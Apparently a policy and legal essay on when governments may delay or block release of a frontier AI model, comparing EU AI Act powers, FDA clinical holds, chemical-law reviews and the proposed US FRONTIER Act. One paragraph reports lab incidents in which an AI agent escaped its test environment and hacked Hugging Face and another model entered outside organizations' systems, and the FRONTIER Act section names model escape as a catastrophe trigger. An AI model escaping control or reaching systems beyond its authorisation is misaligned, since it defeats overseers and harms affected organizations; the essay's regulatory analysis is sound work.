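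The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. It held that the authorities did not have to wait until it was fully apparent that the risk was real and serious. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, and they needed adequate support from the scientific data available at the time. They could depart from their expert committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. In this case, they had evidence that resistance could spread from animals to people, including new Danish research on rats.

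*Pfizer* supports a standard of reasonable grounds better than one that requires only an unresolved test finding. The authorities won because their data pointed towards harm, even though the data did not prove it. An official who could say only that the testers had run out of time would be relying on something close to the hypothetical risk that the court ruled out as a basis for action. The judgment might still allow a brief pause, since the court was considering an open-ended ban and required measures to be proportionate.

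The case also shows that a provisional ban can turn out to be permanent for the company it affects, in this case Pfizer. The 1998 regulation told the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, yet virginiamycin never returned to European feed, and the EU's ban on the last antibiotic growth promoters took effect in 2006. That outcome may well have been right for public health, but the court didn't rule until nearly four years after the 1998 ban.

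### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU has a power written specifically for advanced AI models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with certain duties in the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only the request to reduce a risk depends on the Commission's own evaluation of the model having raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. That phrase is the one most often associated with the power, but it is not the threshold for taking a model off the market.

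Read literally, the text requires the Commission to show more to ask for better safeguards than to ask for a recall. The drafters can hardly have wanted that, and a court would probably use "necessary and appropriate", along with the general EU principle of proportionality, to demand good evidence for a recall. But the text sets no minimum probability or size of harm for a recall. A company that refuses a "request" also risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

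The Commission can investigate on much weaker grounds before it gets that far. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the Act's panel of independent scientists may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model itself. Christoph explains that it may also evaluate a model when the documents it has received are insufficient. The Commission can therefore test a model to resolve an open question, but the Act does not automatically keep the model off the market during testing.

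A newer rule comes closer to an extension. Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a general-purpose model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a "prima facie" (first-sight) finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The pending FRONTIER Act in the US would similarly allow provisional orders based on a preliminary view.

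The requirement to show an infringement could matter more than urgency. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. If Model M's developer had tested for biological misuse and built reasonable safeguards, a worrying result on day 28 would not by itself show that it had broken the law. Officials would have to argue that the safeguards were inadequate, which nobody has yet tested. They would therefore find it harder to stop a careful developer than a careless one with an equally dangerous model.

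Article 5(3) doesn't set an end date for interim measures. A provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving preliminary findings, so it might have to contest an interim order without the underlying documents. It could also argue that the Commission lacked the authority to create the power to order such measures, since the regulation cites parts of the Act that deal with evaluations and fines.

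There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 93 since its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It prefers to start with informal talks, which *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission) calls "a first tool of choice". *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests for information to August 24, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

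The Act's first real enforcement test concerns incidents that happened while companies were testing models. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that the Commission found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers question whether it can go further, because the Act exempts research before a model reaches the market. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from testing.

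In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers that urged EU leaders to ensure the Act is fully enforced, from evaluations to removal from the market. So there is no decided case under Article 93 to show what "necessary and appropriate" means.

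### Some question is always open

The problem with extending a hold because of an unresolved finding is that every model will always have open questions. Testers can always try another prompt, another language or another week of attacks, and tests on AI models leave more questions open than most tests do. An official who wanted to keep Model M off the market could truthfully cite an open question every month and extend the hold each time. The hold would become an approval scheme in which the developer couldn't release the model until officials had no more questions.

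Four limits would make this harder. The order would have to name a question, identify a test that could answer it, and set a deadline, and officials could not extend the hold again on the same facts. Each limit has a counterpart in the laws above.

The named question should be one that the developer as well as the testers can work on, such as "Can someone with an undergraduate biology degree get past the safeguards within a week?" "Is Model M safe?" would not be specific enough. The order should also state which result would lead to release. If officials would seek a ban whatever the result, or allow release whatever the result, the question isn't material and there is no reason to wait for the answer.

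The requirement for a test that could answer the question is the most demanding limit, and it would sometimes block an extension that many people would want. For example, no three-week test can show whether Model M would help a group build a weapon over two years. Officials worried about that would have to rely on reasonable grounds or make a fuller finding of danger. The justification for the requirement is that officials would be no better able to decide after a three-week extension in which nobody learned anything.

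A delay can be useful even if the testers learn nothing new. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a month's delay lets companies fix some of them before attackers get the model. A statute could allow such a delay, but it should do so as a separate ground with its own limits, so that officials don't describe every precaution as a test.

A deadline might tempt a developer to stall. It could hand over its records on day 29 and then complain that the government was slow. TSCA denies a refund to a company that has withheld required information or unduly delayed the review. An AI statute could add a day to the hold for each day the developer was late. It should not let officials stop the clock with the developer's consent, or the cap will become ineffective, as EPA's has.

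A ban on repeat orders has to define what counts as a new fact. Officials could split one question into three and ask them one after another, so the first order should have to include every question they already know about. But a test of the biology safeguards might reveal by accident that the model can hack into banks, and the rule should let officials act on that discovery. The developer may also retrain the model partway through, which makes some of the earlier results obsolete. A cap on total time, such as TSCA's 90 days, is a useful backstop because it applies even when people disagree about what is new.

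These limits are useful in court because a judge who can't tell whether Model M is dangerous can still check, within a day or two, whether the order specifies a question, a test and a date, and whether officials have asked the same question before. The judge would probably defer to officials on whether the question matters, which would leave some room for abuse, though only for a few weeks if the cap held.

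The limits also rule out an unresolved finding as a basis for prohibition. A prohibition has no deadline and doesn't depend on any test result. To impose one, the government has to make a finding about the danger itself.

### Extending the hold on Model M

The two forms can lead to different results when the facts change slightly. The first row below describes Model M as the testers reported it, and the other rows change some of those facts.

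| What the testers have on day 28 | Reasonable grounds? | Unresolved finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful weapons help in some trials, safeguards untested | Probably | Yes |
| No biology trials at all, because access came late | No | Yes |
| Useful help in most trials, safeguards tested and broken, nothing important left to test | Yes | No |
| Clean results from every planned trial, but a senior official remains uneasy | No | No |

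In the actual case, reasonable grounds depend on details that the day-28 report leaves out. If Model M supplied a missing step that experts regard as difficult, even in three trials out of fifty, that specific fact points to danger, and the developer's untested assurance doesn't remove the suspicion. If the "useful help" was a summary of a textbook chapter, a judge might well find the suspicion unreasonable. The testers should put these details in writing before day 30.

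The choice between the two standards matters most in the second row. Under a reasonable-grounds standard, the developer can release a model that nobody outside the company has tested for biological misuse, so a developer that expects bad results has a reason to delay access. An unresolved-finding standard avoids this problem by allowing the government to extend the hold. But the government may have caused the delay by having too few testers, and a developer shouldn't lose weeks of sales because an agency is short of staff. One answer is to allow the extension whoever caused the delay, but make it much shorter when the government is at fault.

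In the third row, the most alarming result fails one of the tests because the officials no longer need time to learn anything. They could use reasonable grounds to hold the model briefly while they prepare a case for prohibition, much as a UK authority must start proceedings before its suspension notice runs out.

For the actual Model M, officials could order a 21-day extension, ending on day 51, to find out whether the safeguards stop a person who spends a week trying to get round them. Several testers would each get a week with the public version, and officials would specify in the order how much help beyond published sources would count as a failure. If the safeguards held, the developer could release the model that day. If they failed, officials would have much better evidence for a prohibition than they had on day 28. If the results were still ambiguous, officials could not order another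 21 days to investigate the same question. They would have to make a stronger finding on the evidence they had or let the hold lapse.

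## Unreasonable and significant risk: the test for stopping drug trials

Drug law has a wording for a stronger finding: "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". Before a company can test a new drug on people, it has to send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal data, its manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. Under the federal rules published online in the eCFR, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives this application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. The best-known ground for a hold is that the trial would expose people to such a risk.

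If the FDA does nothing, the company (the trial's "sponsor") may start after the 30 days. If the agency orders a clinical hold, the sponsor has to wait for permission, even if the FDA misses its own deadlines. A clinical hold has no end date, so it is closer to a prohibition than to an extension, except that the sponsor can end it by fixing the problem.

FDA staff can tell a sponsor that they are worried or want more data, but this is advice with no legal force unless the FDA also issues a hold order. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have treated the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 as advice, although a company that needs its regulator's goodwill might still comply.

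### The grounds for a hold

Phase 1 trials are the first tests of a drug in people, typically 20 to 80 of them. The FDA can put a Phase 1 trial on hold on any of five grounds, only one of which requires the agency to find that the trial is dangerous.

As an example of a reason for a hold, FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives a sponsor's plan to dose everyone at the same time with a drug that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. In London in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men the experimental antibody TGN1412 minutes apart, and all six suffered organ failure. If the doctors had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have injured only one man.

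The FDA can also hold a trial if the doctors running it lack the right training and experience. The investigator brochure summarizes for those doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug. If it is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete, the FDA can hold the trial whether or not the drug is safe.

In 2000, the FDA rule *Clinical hold for products intended for life threatening conditions* added a ground that has more to do with fairness. Sponsors had been excluding people from trials for deadly diseases because the drug might harm their fertility or a future child. The FDA can now generally put such a trial on hold if it excludes men or women for that reason.

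The remaining ground for a hold, and the most useful one for AI, is that the application lacks the information the FDA needs to assess the risks. *Clinical Hold Decision*, an archived page from the FDA's drug-review center (CDER), describes a hold as a tool the center uses when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study avoids unreasonable risk. A reviewer who cannot confirm that a drug is safe enough can therefore hold the trial without showing that the drug is dangerous.

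This resembles an unresolved test finding, but the sponsor has more protection. The missing information must be something the regulations already require, and they list in detail what an application must contain. A sponsor can check its application against the list before submitting it. An AI developer could do the same only if the government published a list of the tests it expected.

For Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, which test whether the drug works and involve more people, the FDA can also impose a hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". The FDA reasoned in the preamble to its 1987 rules, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, that a badly designed trial exposes people to risk without anyone learning anything from it. The agency chose the word "clearly" to make such holds hard to justify, and it left design out of Phase 1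 so as not to obstruct early research. A government reviewing AI models might likewise let developers judge whether a model is any good.

### Holding a trial for lack of information

A dispute over the drug tradipitant shows how strong the information ground is in court. Vanda Pharmaceuticals was developing the drug for gastroparesis, a condition in which the stomach empties too slowly. Fierce Biotech's *FDA wins legal dispute with Vanda over partial clinical hold* reports that in April 2018 the company proposed letting patients take it for another 52 weeks after a trial. In December the FDA ordered a partial hold. The agency had concluded that it could not properly assess the risks of long-term use, according to Judge John Bates's *Memorandum Opinion*.

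The FDA wanted a nine-month toxicity study in a non-rodent species. FDAnews' *Court Rules in Favor of FDA Over Partial Clinical Hold* reports that the agency said earlier animal studies showed troubling signs of toxicity, and it needed to see whether these got worse with time. Shorter human trials could go ahead. Vanda objected that the demand came from an FDA guidance document, which does not have the force of law.

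The court first sent the case back so that the FDA could explain itself in full, while the agency asked for the hold to stay in place (FDA Law Blog, *A Doggone Shame for Vanda*). Judge Bates ruled for the FDA on January 31, 2020 (Mezher, 2020, *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit*). He found that the hold rested on the regulation, and he largely deferred to the agency's science. FDA Law Blog's *Paw Shucks* comments that such deference is almost impossible to overcome without a clear error or misconduct.

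Vanda waited 13 months for a ruling, and the FDA never had to show that long-term use of tradipitant would hurt anyone. A legislature that copied only "unreasonable and significant risk" into an AI statute would give its officials a much harder job than FDA reviewers have. If it also let officials impose a hold for insufficient information, they would seldom need to make the risk finding, at least until the developer had submitted all the required information.

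### Weighing risk against benefit

The clinical hold also has a basis in statute. Section 505(i)(3) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, allows a hold when a drug represents "an unreasonable risk" to the people in the trial. Officials must consider the investigators' qualifications, the information about the drug, the design of the trial, the disease, and the participants' health. A drug that damages bone marrow may be worth testing on leukemia patients who have run out of treatments, but testing it as a hay fever cure on otherwise healthy students would be indefensible.

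The word "significant" appears in the FDA's regulation but not in the statute. The FDA added it in 1987, ten years before Congress wrote the clinical hold into the statute and let the agency keep its existing grounds.

The FDA distinguished "significant" from "unreasonable" risk in its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004), which banned supplements made from ephedra, a herbal stimulant people took to lose weight. "Significant" concerns the risk alone, while "unreasonable" compares the risk with the benefit. A large risk can be reasonable if the benefit is large enough, and a fairly small one can be unreasonable if there is hardly any benefit.

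In the longest controlled study of ephedra, people who took it with kola nut, a source of caffeine, lost about 12 pounds in six months, compared with about 6 pounds for people on a placebo. The ephedra group also had faster heart rates and slightly higher blood pressure. The FDA concluded that a modest, short-term weight loss did not justify a higher risk of heart attack and stroke.

The supplements law allows a ban for a "significant *or* unreasonable" risk, so the FDA did not have to show that the danger from ephedra was large. The clinical-hold regulation requires the risk to be both significant and unreasonable, so a reviewer cannot use it to stop a trial over a trivial risk, even if the drug is probably useless.

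The courts have accepted this reading of "unreasonable". *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, the Department of Justice's 2007 brief defending the ephedra ban, cites *Merck v. Integra* (2005), in which the Supreme Court interpreted the clinical-hold statute as calling for a comparison of a trial's risks and benefits. The brief also says that a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2006 and held that the FDA must prove that the risks outweigh the benefits. The agency had investigated ephedra for seven years and collected about 19,000 reports of bad reactions. Officials with 30 days to review a model would have to weigh its risks and benefits much more roughly.

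### Compared with what?

Whether a risk is reasonable also depends on the alternatives. For example, the FDA can put a loosely designed trial on hold if another drug for the same patients has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. For an AI model, the alternatives are the models people can already use and safer ways of releasing the new one.

Releasing Model M adds little risk if someone could get the same weapons advice from an older model. This argument is fair, but dangerous if every developer makes it in turn. Ten releases that each raised the chance of an attack by 10 percent over the previous model would together raise it by about 160 percent, though no single release would look unreasonable. Officials could avoid this by measuring each model against a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with the models on sale in a given year.

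Whether a risk is unreasonable can also depend on whether there is a safer way to release the model. If most customers would find Model M almost as useful with its biology features switched off, leaving them on brings little extra benefit, and even a modest extra risk may be unreasonable. Drug regulators use partial holds in a similar way. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* describes a partial hold that let a trial proceed but limited it to 90 doses of the drug. The FDA lifted that limit after agreeing with Vanda, the drug's maker, that people would take it for motion sickness only occasionally.

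An AI statute would also have to settle which benefits count. In the ephedra case, the FDA refused to consider the argument that supplements cost people less than prescription drugs. AI developers would point to new medicines, higher productivity and their country's lead over its rivals. If "staying ahead of China" counts as a benefit, an official could find almost any risk reasonable. Counting only benefits that the developer has already demonstrated could make the risk of almost any new model unreasonable, because nobody has used it yet. Leaving this open would bring back much of the discretion that US officials had in June 2026.

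The benefit at stake also depends on how long the restriction lasts. The public loses three weeks of using the model under a three-week extension and all use of it under a prohibition. The requirement that the risk be "unreasonable" therefore makes a long restriction harder to justify than a short one, even without separate standards for each.

### Putting a number on "significant"

The clinical-hold regulation gives no figure for a significant risk. The usual guide is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision, in which Justice Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death is plainly too small and that one in a thousand might well be enough. He also wrote that the requirement is not "a mathematical straitjacket", so an agency does not have to calculate the exact probability of harm. It can make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists support them.

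The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lost because it had not made even a rough finding of this sort. It argued that because no level of a cancer-causing chemical is known to be safe, the industry had to prove that its preferred limit was safe. An industry witness had estimated that the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected this estimate but did not produce its own.

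The industry's figure was fairly helpful to OSHA. Over a 45-year working life, two deaths every six years among 30,000 people comes to about one death for every 2,000 workers. That is half of Stevens's one in a thousand, and far closer to it than to one in a billion. OSHA might have won if it had accepted the figure and explained why it thought the risk significant. Instead, it had to start again, and it did not bring back the stricter limit until 1987, this time with risk estimates. In the meantime, employers could legally expose workers to ten times as much benzene. An AI agency that skips its risk estimate to save time could face a similar delay.

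Only three justices joined the part of the opinion that contains the two figures and requires the agency to show that a significant risk is more likely than not. Justice Powell joined most of the rest. ELR's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* summarizes his separate view that OSHA had not met its burden of proof and should also have shown that the costs bore a reasonable relation to the benefits. Justice Rehnquist voted against OSHA because he thought Congress had delegated a choice it should have made itself. The part joined by only three justices is therefore not formally binding, but OSHA has followed it ever since and treats a risk of one death per thousand workers over a career as clearly significant.

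The benzene decision left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to. Once OSHA finds a significant risk, it can require whatever protection is feasible. An AI law with "significant risk" as its only test might work the same way, in which case a developer could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to its usefulness.

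The benzene figures do not transfer directly to AI, because they measure the risk to one worker. Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-hundred chance of an attack that kills 10,000 Americans. The expected number of deaths is 100, even though the average American's chance of dying in the attack is only about one in 3.4 million, which sounds negligible. A statute for AI should therefore state the probability of the event, for example "a one-in-a-thousand chance, within two years, of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people". It should also require officials to count only attacks that would not have happened without the model.

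OSHA also had data on worker deaths. One study in the record found seven more leukemia deaths than expected among about 600 exposed workers over 25 years. Nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted weapons, so any estimate for Model M would depend heavily on expert judgment.

### How a clinical hold ends

Before ordering a hold, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone with a brief reason, but must send the sponsor a full written explanation within 30 days. When the FDA drafted these rules, one commenter wanted 48 hours' notice of safety holds, and another wanted most other holds to wait until the sponsor had used up its appeals. The agency refused both requests because its reviewers have little time before a trial can start.

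To end the hold, the sponsor sends a "complete response", which must address every problem listed in the order. The FDA must reply in writing within 30 days and give reasons if it keeps the hold. A sponsor that disagrees with the FDA on the science can ask for a meeting with senior officials and suggest inviting outside experts, but the FDA decides whether to invite them.

If all the trials in an application stay on hold for a year, the FDA may move the application to inactive status, after giving the sponsor 30 days to object. In 1987 the agency described this as a way to "clear the books", and said that a continuing dispute over the hold might be a good reason to keep an application active. If the application stays inactive for five years, the FDA can start to terminate it. These periods are tolerable for a drug, which may have many years of patent protection left, but they would be far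 too long for an AI model.

The FDA can also terminate an application because of the danger itself, under the rules in eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*.

| Action on a Phase 1 trial | Finding about the danger | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | Unreasonable and significant risk | Discussion first if possible, then an order by phone or in writing |
| Ordinary termination | Unreasonable and significant risk | Written proposal, 30 days to respond, then a chance of a hearing |
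| Immediate termination | Immediate and substantial danger to people's health | Written notice, with a chance of a hearing afterwards |

Ordinary termination requires the same finding about risk as a hold, but it gives the sponsor more opportunity to argue. If the sponsor answers a proposed termination and the FDA is not satisfied, the agency must explain why, and the sponsor then has ten days to request a hearing. Immediate termination skips these steps, so the FDA has to find a graver danger. Its standard also omits the word "unreasonable" and, read literally, doesn't require the agency to weigh the drug's benefits.

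These rules offer limited support for letting the government prohibit an AI model on the same finding that justifies a hold, because termination changes less for a drug sponsor than prohibition does for an AI developer. A sponsor under a full clinical hold already cannot give the drug to anyone, and after a termination it can still propose new trials in a new application. An AI developer whose short extension turns into a prohibition loses the product.

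### California and New York

Two state legislatures have tried to use "unreasonable risk" as a test for releasing AI models. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban, which covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

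Both bills left out "significant", perhaps because harms on that scale made a separate minimum seem unnecessary. But a severe harm can be very unlikely. A one-in-a-billion chance of mass casualties would still be a risk of critical harm, and only the word "unreasonable", which neither bill defined, would stop the state from acting on it.

The bills also differed from the clinical hold in who decided. The developer would judge its own model before release, and the state attorney general could sue the developer if that judgment was wrong. Neither bill gave an agency a set period to review and block a model. Drug sponsors have a duty similar to the developer's, in addition to the FDA's powers. A sponsor that determines that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the trials concerned within five working days and tell the FDA.

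Supporters of the California bill could point out that courts have applied reasonableness to dangerous products for generations. Opponents replied that juries have experience with faulty ladders but none with AI-assisted weapons, so a developer could not predict what a court would accept. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people would use them in risky settings.

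Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The new version is modeled on a California law from earlier that year, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither state kept "unreasonable risk" as a test for release, so no court has had to decide what the phrase means for an AI model.

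### Volunteers and bystanders

People in drug trials have normally agreed to take part after a doctor explained the risks. Phase 1 trials are small, and the danger is mostly to the participants. Someone killed in an attack planned with Model M's help would not have agreed to the risk, and thousands of others might die too.

Drug law is more cautious when people can't consent. Researchers sometimes test emergency treatments on patients who are unconscious, such as after a cardiac arrest. They must first consult the community where the trial will run and tell the public about it, and the treatment must have some prospect of directly benefiting the patients. The FDA can hold the trial if the sponsor doesn't meet these conditions. By the same reasoning, officials should accept less risk to bystanders from a model than they would for informed volunteers.

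Trials also give more warning. Doctors monitor each participant, sponsors must report serious unexpected reactions within 15 days, and the FDA can stop the trial after the first one. A drug that passes Phase 1 still needs later trials and approval before anyone can sell it, so the agency has several more chances to correct a mistake. By contrast, a government often can't completely stop an AI model after its release.

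A developer could make a release more like a trial by starting with a few hundred vetted users and monitoring what they do. That would help with the lack of warning, though the people at risk from an attack would still be bystanders who hadn't agreed to the risk.

A hold on a finished model also withholds more immediate benefits than a hold on a Phase 1 trial, which favors the developer. Millions of people could have used the model the next day, whereas patients could not have bought the drug for years anyway, and it will probably fail in later testing. The FDA's wording can accommodate all these differences, since officials would weigh the extra benefits and the missing consent. But they could not simply adopt the level of risk that the FDA tolerates in drug trials.

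### A clinical hold for Model M

If Congress applied the clinical-hold rules to AI models, the officials reviewing Model M would find it hard to show an unreasonable and significant risk on day 28. They don't know how much the model's help adds to what someone could find in a library, or whether the safeguards would block that help. They also have no estimate of how many people would try to use the model for an attack.

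The information ground would be much easier to satisfy. One of the FDA's examples is an application with a safety signal that the sponsor has not studied sufficiently, and Model M's help with weapons and its untested safeguards fit that description well. If the developer had left the biology results out of the technical report it planned to publish with the model, officials could also object to that, as the FDA can with an incomplete investigator brochure.

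Officials could call the developer on day 29, discuss the problem and order a hold the same day. They would have to give it full written reasons by day 59. If the developer sent in the results of its safeguard tests on day 45, officials would have until day 75 to reply, and the developer could not release the model even if officials missed that deadline. A 21-day extension for a specific test would have ended on day 51. A partial hold would be less burdensome, because the developer could release Model M at once with the biology features switched off.

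Suppose the tests then show that a patient biology student can get past the safeguards within a week. In making the finding about risk, officials might estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that, within two years, someone uses Model M to carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people and would not otherwise have happened. Most people would call that risk significant. But the expected toll is ten deaths, and a model that helped doctors could plausibly save more lives than that.

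If switching off the biology features would preserve most of the medical benefit, officials can find the risk of a full release unreasonable without settling how that risk compares with the benefit. They would allow the restricted version and forbid the full one. The decision is harder if the model's medical usefulness depends on the biology features, though the developer might still be able to offer them to vetted laboratories.

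If the developer wants to publish the weights, neither compromise would work, because users could restore the missing features. Officials would have to choose between full release and none. Some would allow release because of the average benefit. Others would refuse to take even a small chance of 10,000 deaths, however large that benefit, and officials could not tell from the word "unreasonable" which choice was right.

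## Imminent or substantially likely catastrophe

A stricter kind of law would let officials block a model only if it threatened an imminent or very likely catastrophe. Officials would not have to weigh the model's benefits, and developers could release all other models on schedule. Several proposals in Congress take some form of this approach. The most detailed is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

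### Why wait for an emergency

One reason for a high threshold is that it keeps needless delays rare. If officials can stop a model over any serious concern, they will sometimes stop a safe one. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, wants oversight that doesn't undermine American innovation, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But this argument is stronger against long blocks than short ones, so a legislator could accept it and still allow a three-week extension on reasonable grounds.

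Another reason is the risk of political abuse. An official who wants to punish a company can call almost any model an "unacceptable risk", the phrase behind the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic. It is harder to show with facts that a model could soon help kill more than 50 people. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in July that even if the June decision was justified, the government had relied on ad hoc powers and given the company no due process.

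A strictly worded standard offers weak protection if the official who wants to act also decides whether it is met. US law lets a president impose emergency economic sanctions only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and presidents have declared dozens of such threats.

Supporters also want predictability. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", and the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe in numbers. A developer whose model might help students cheat or produce spam would know that the emergency power doesn't apply. But the numbers cover only the size of the harm, so a developer would still have to guess how likely that harm must be for the power to apply.

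### What the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophe

Obernolte and his cosponsors introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The provisions below come from the July 22 text, which the sponsors may have revised since.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

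- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The single-incident rule excludes some very large harms. If a model helped thousands of criminals steal a total of $2 billion in separate frauds, the Secretary could not use this power. The Act also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a small model built for biology could be outside it, however dangerous.

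A developer would have to report a loss of control, such as an AI's escape, as a safety incident, but that alone would not be enough for an emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, notes that the provisions with "actual teeth" apply only when there is a catastrophic risk.

The definition partly settles whether a developer can defend a new model by pointing to an old one. It excludes information that people can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so the developer can cite a library book but not a rival's chatbot. A court would probably reject the argument that help from a chatbot on general sale is "publicly available" and that repeating it is therefore not the kind of weapons help the Act covers. That reading would leave the words "other than a foundation model" with no effect.

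The Act sets no minimum probability. "Material" presumably rules out trivial risks, and a court might borrow its meaning from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on both its probability and its size. By that reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths could well be material.

The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now or soon will, even if the deaths would come later.

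The definition also does not mention benefits. Elsewhere in the Act, the benchmark that outside auditors would apply to the largest developers does weigh benefits against risks. Because the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, the Secretary could consider benefits when deciding whether to issue one, but a developer could not defeat the finding by showing that its model would save more lives than it endangered.

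### From a provisional order to a renewal

The warning could come from the government's own testers or from one of those outside auditors, which the Act calls independent verification organizations. According to Rep. Trahan's office, an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor. A smaller company could train an equally capable model, and no one outside the company would have a duty to report such a risk.

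The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, a short restriction based on a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem or argue its case. If the Secretary decides the danger is too imminent to wait, the order can take effect immediately, with a written explanation.

| Step | What the Secretary needs | Time limit | Who can check it |
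|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination | 45 days at most | The Secretary, at a hearing the developer can request |
| Final order | A written finding, with facts and main reasons | 90 days | The federal trial court in Washington |
| Renewal | A new finding on the facts at that time | 90 days each time, with no limit on the number | The same court |

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the developer's case and before the provisional order expires. If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the restriction ends, and officials can't impose another provisional order unless the facts are materially different. This deadline favors the developer, unlike those in chemicals and drug law.

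Every order must describe what the developer may not do, what would end the restriction, and any available fix. Anthropic had no such published list in June. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions or the imminent risk is gone, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

The Secretary can limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, so an order could forbid a developer from publishing a model's weights but let it sell access through its own servers. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer can't escape it by retraining the model under a new name. Each day of violation could cost $10 million, and a person who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

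The Secretary could turn a final order into a prohibition by renewing it until the model was obsolete. The requirement for a new finding makes this harder, but making such findings can become routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year for more than four decades. An AI developer could challenge each renewal in court, but it wouldn't get another hearing before the Secretary, because the Act provides one only for provisional orders.

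### How much evidence is "adequate"

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Act doesn't define this phrase, but government contracting rules also use it. Under those rules, an agency can suspend a company from federal contracts if it has adequate evidence of fraud, meaning enough information to support a reasonable belief that fraud occurred. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington compared this standard to the probable cause needed for an arrest. Barring a contractor for a period of years generally requires a preponderance of the evidence.

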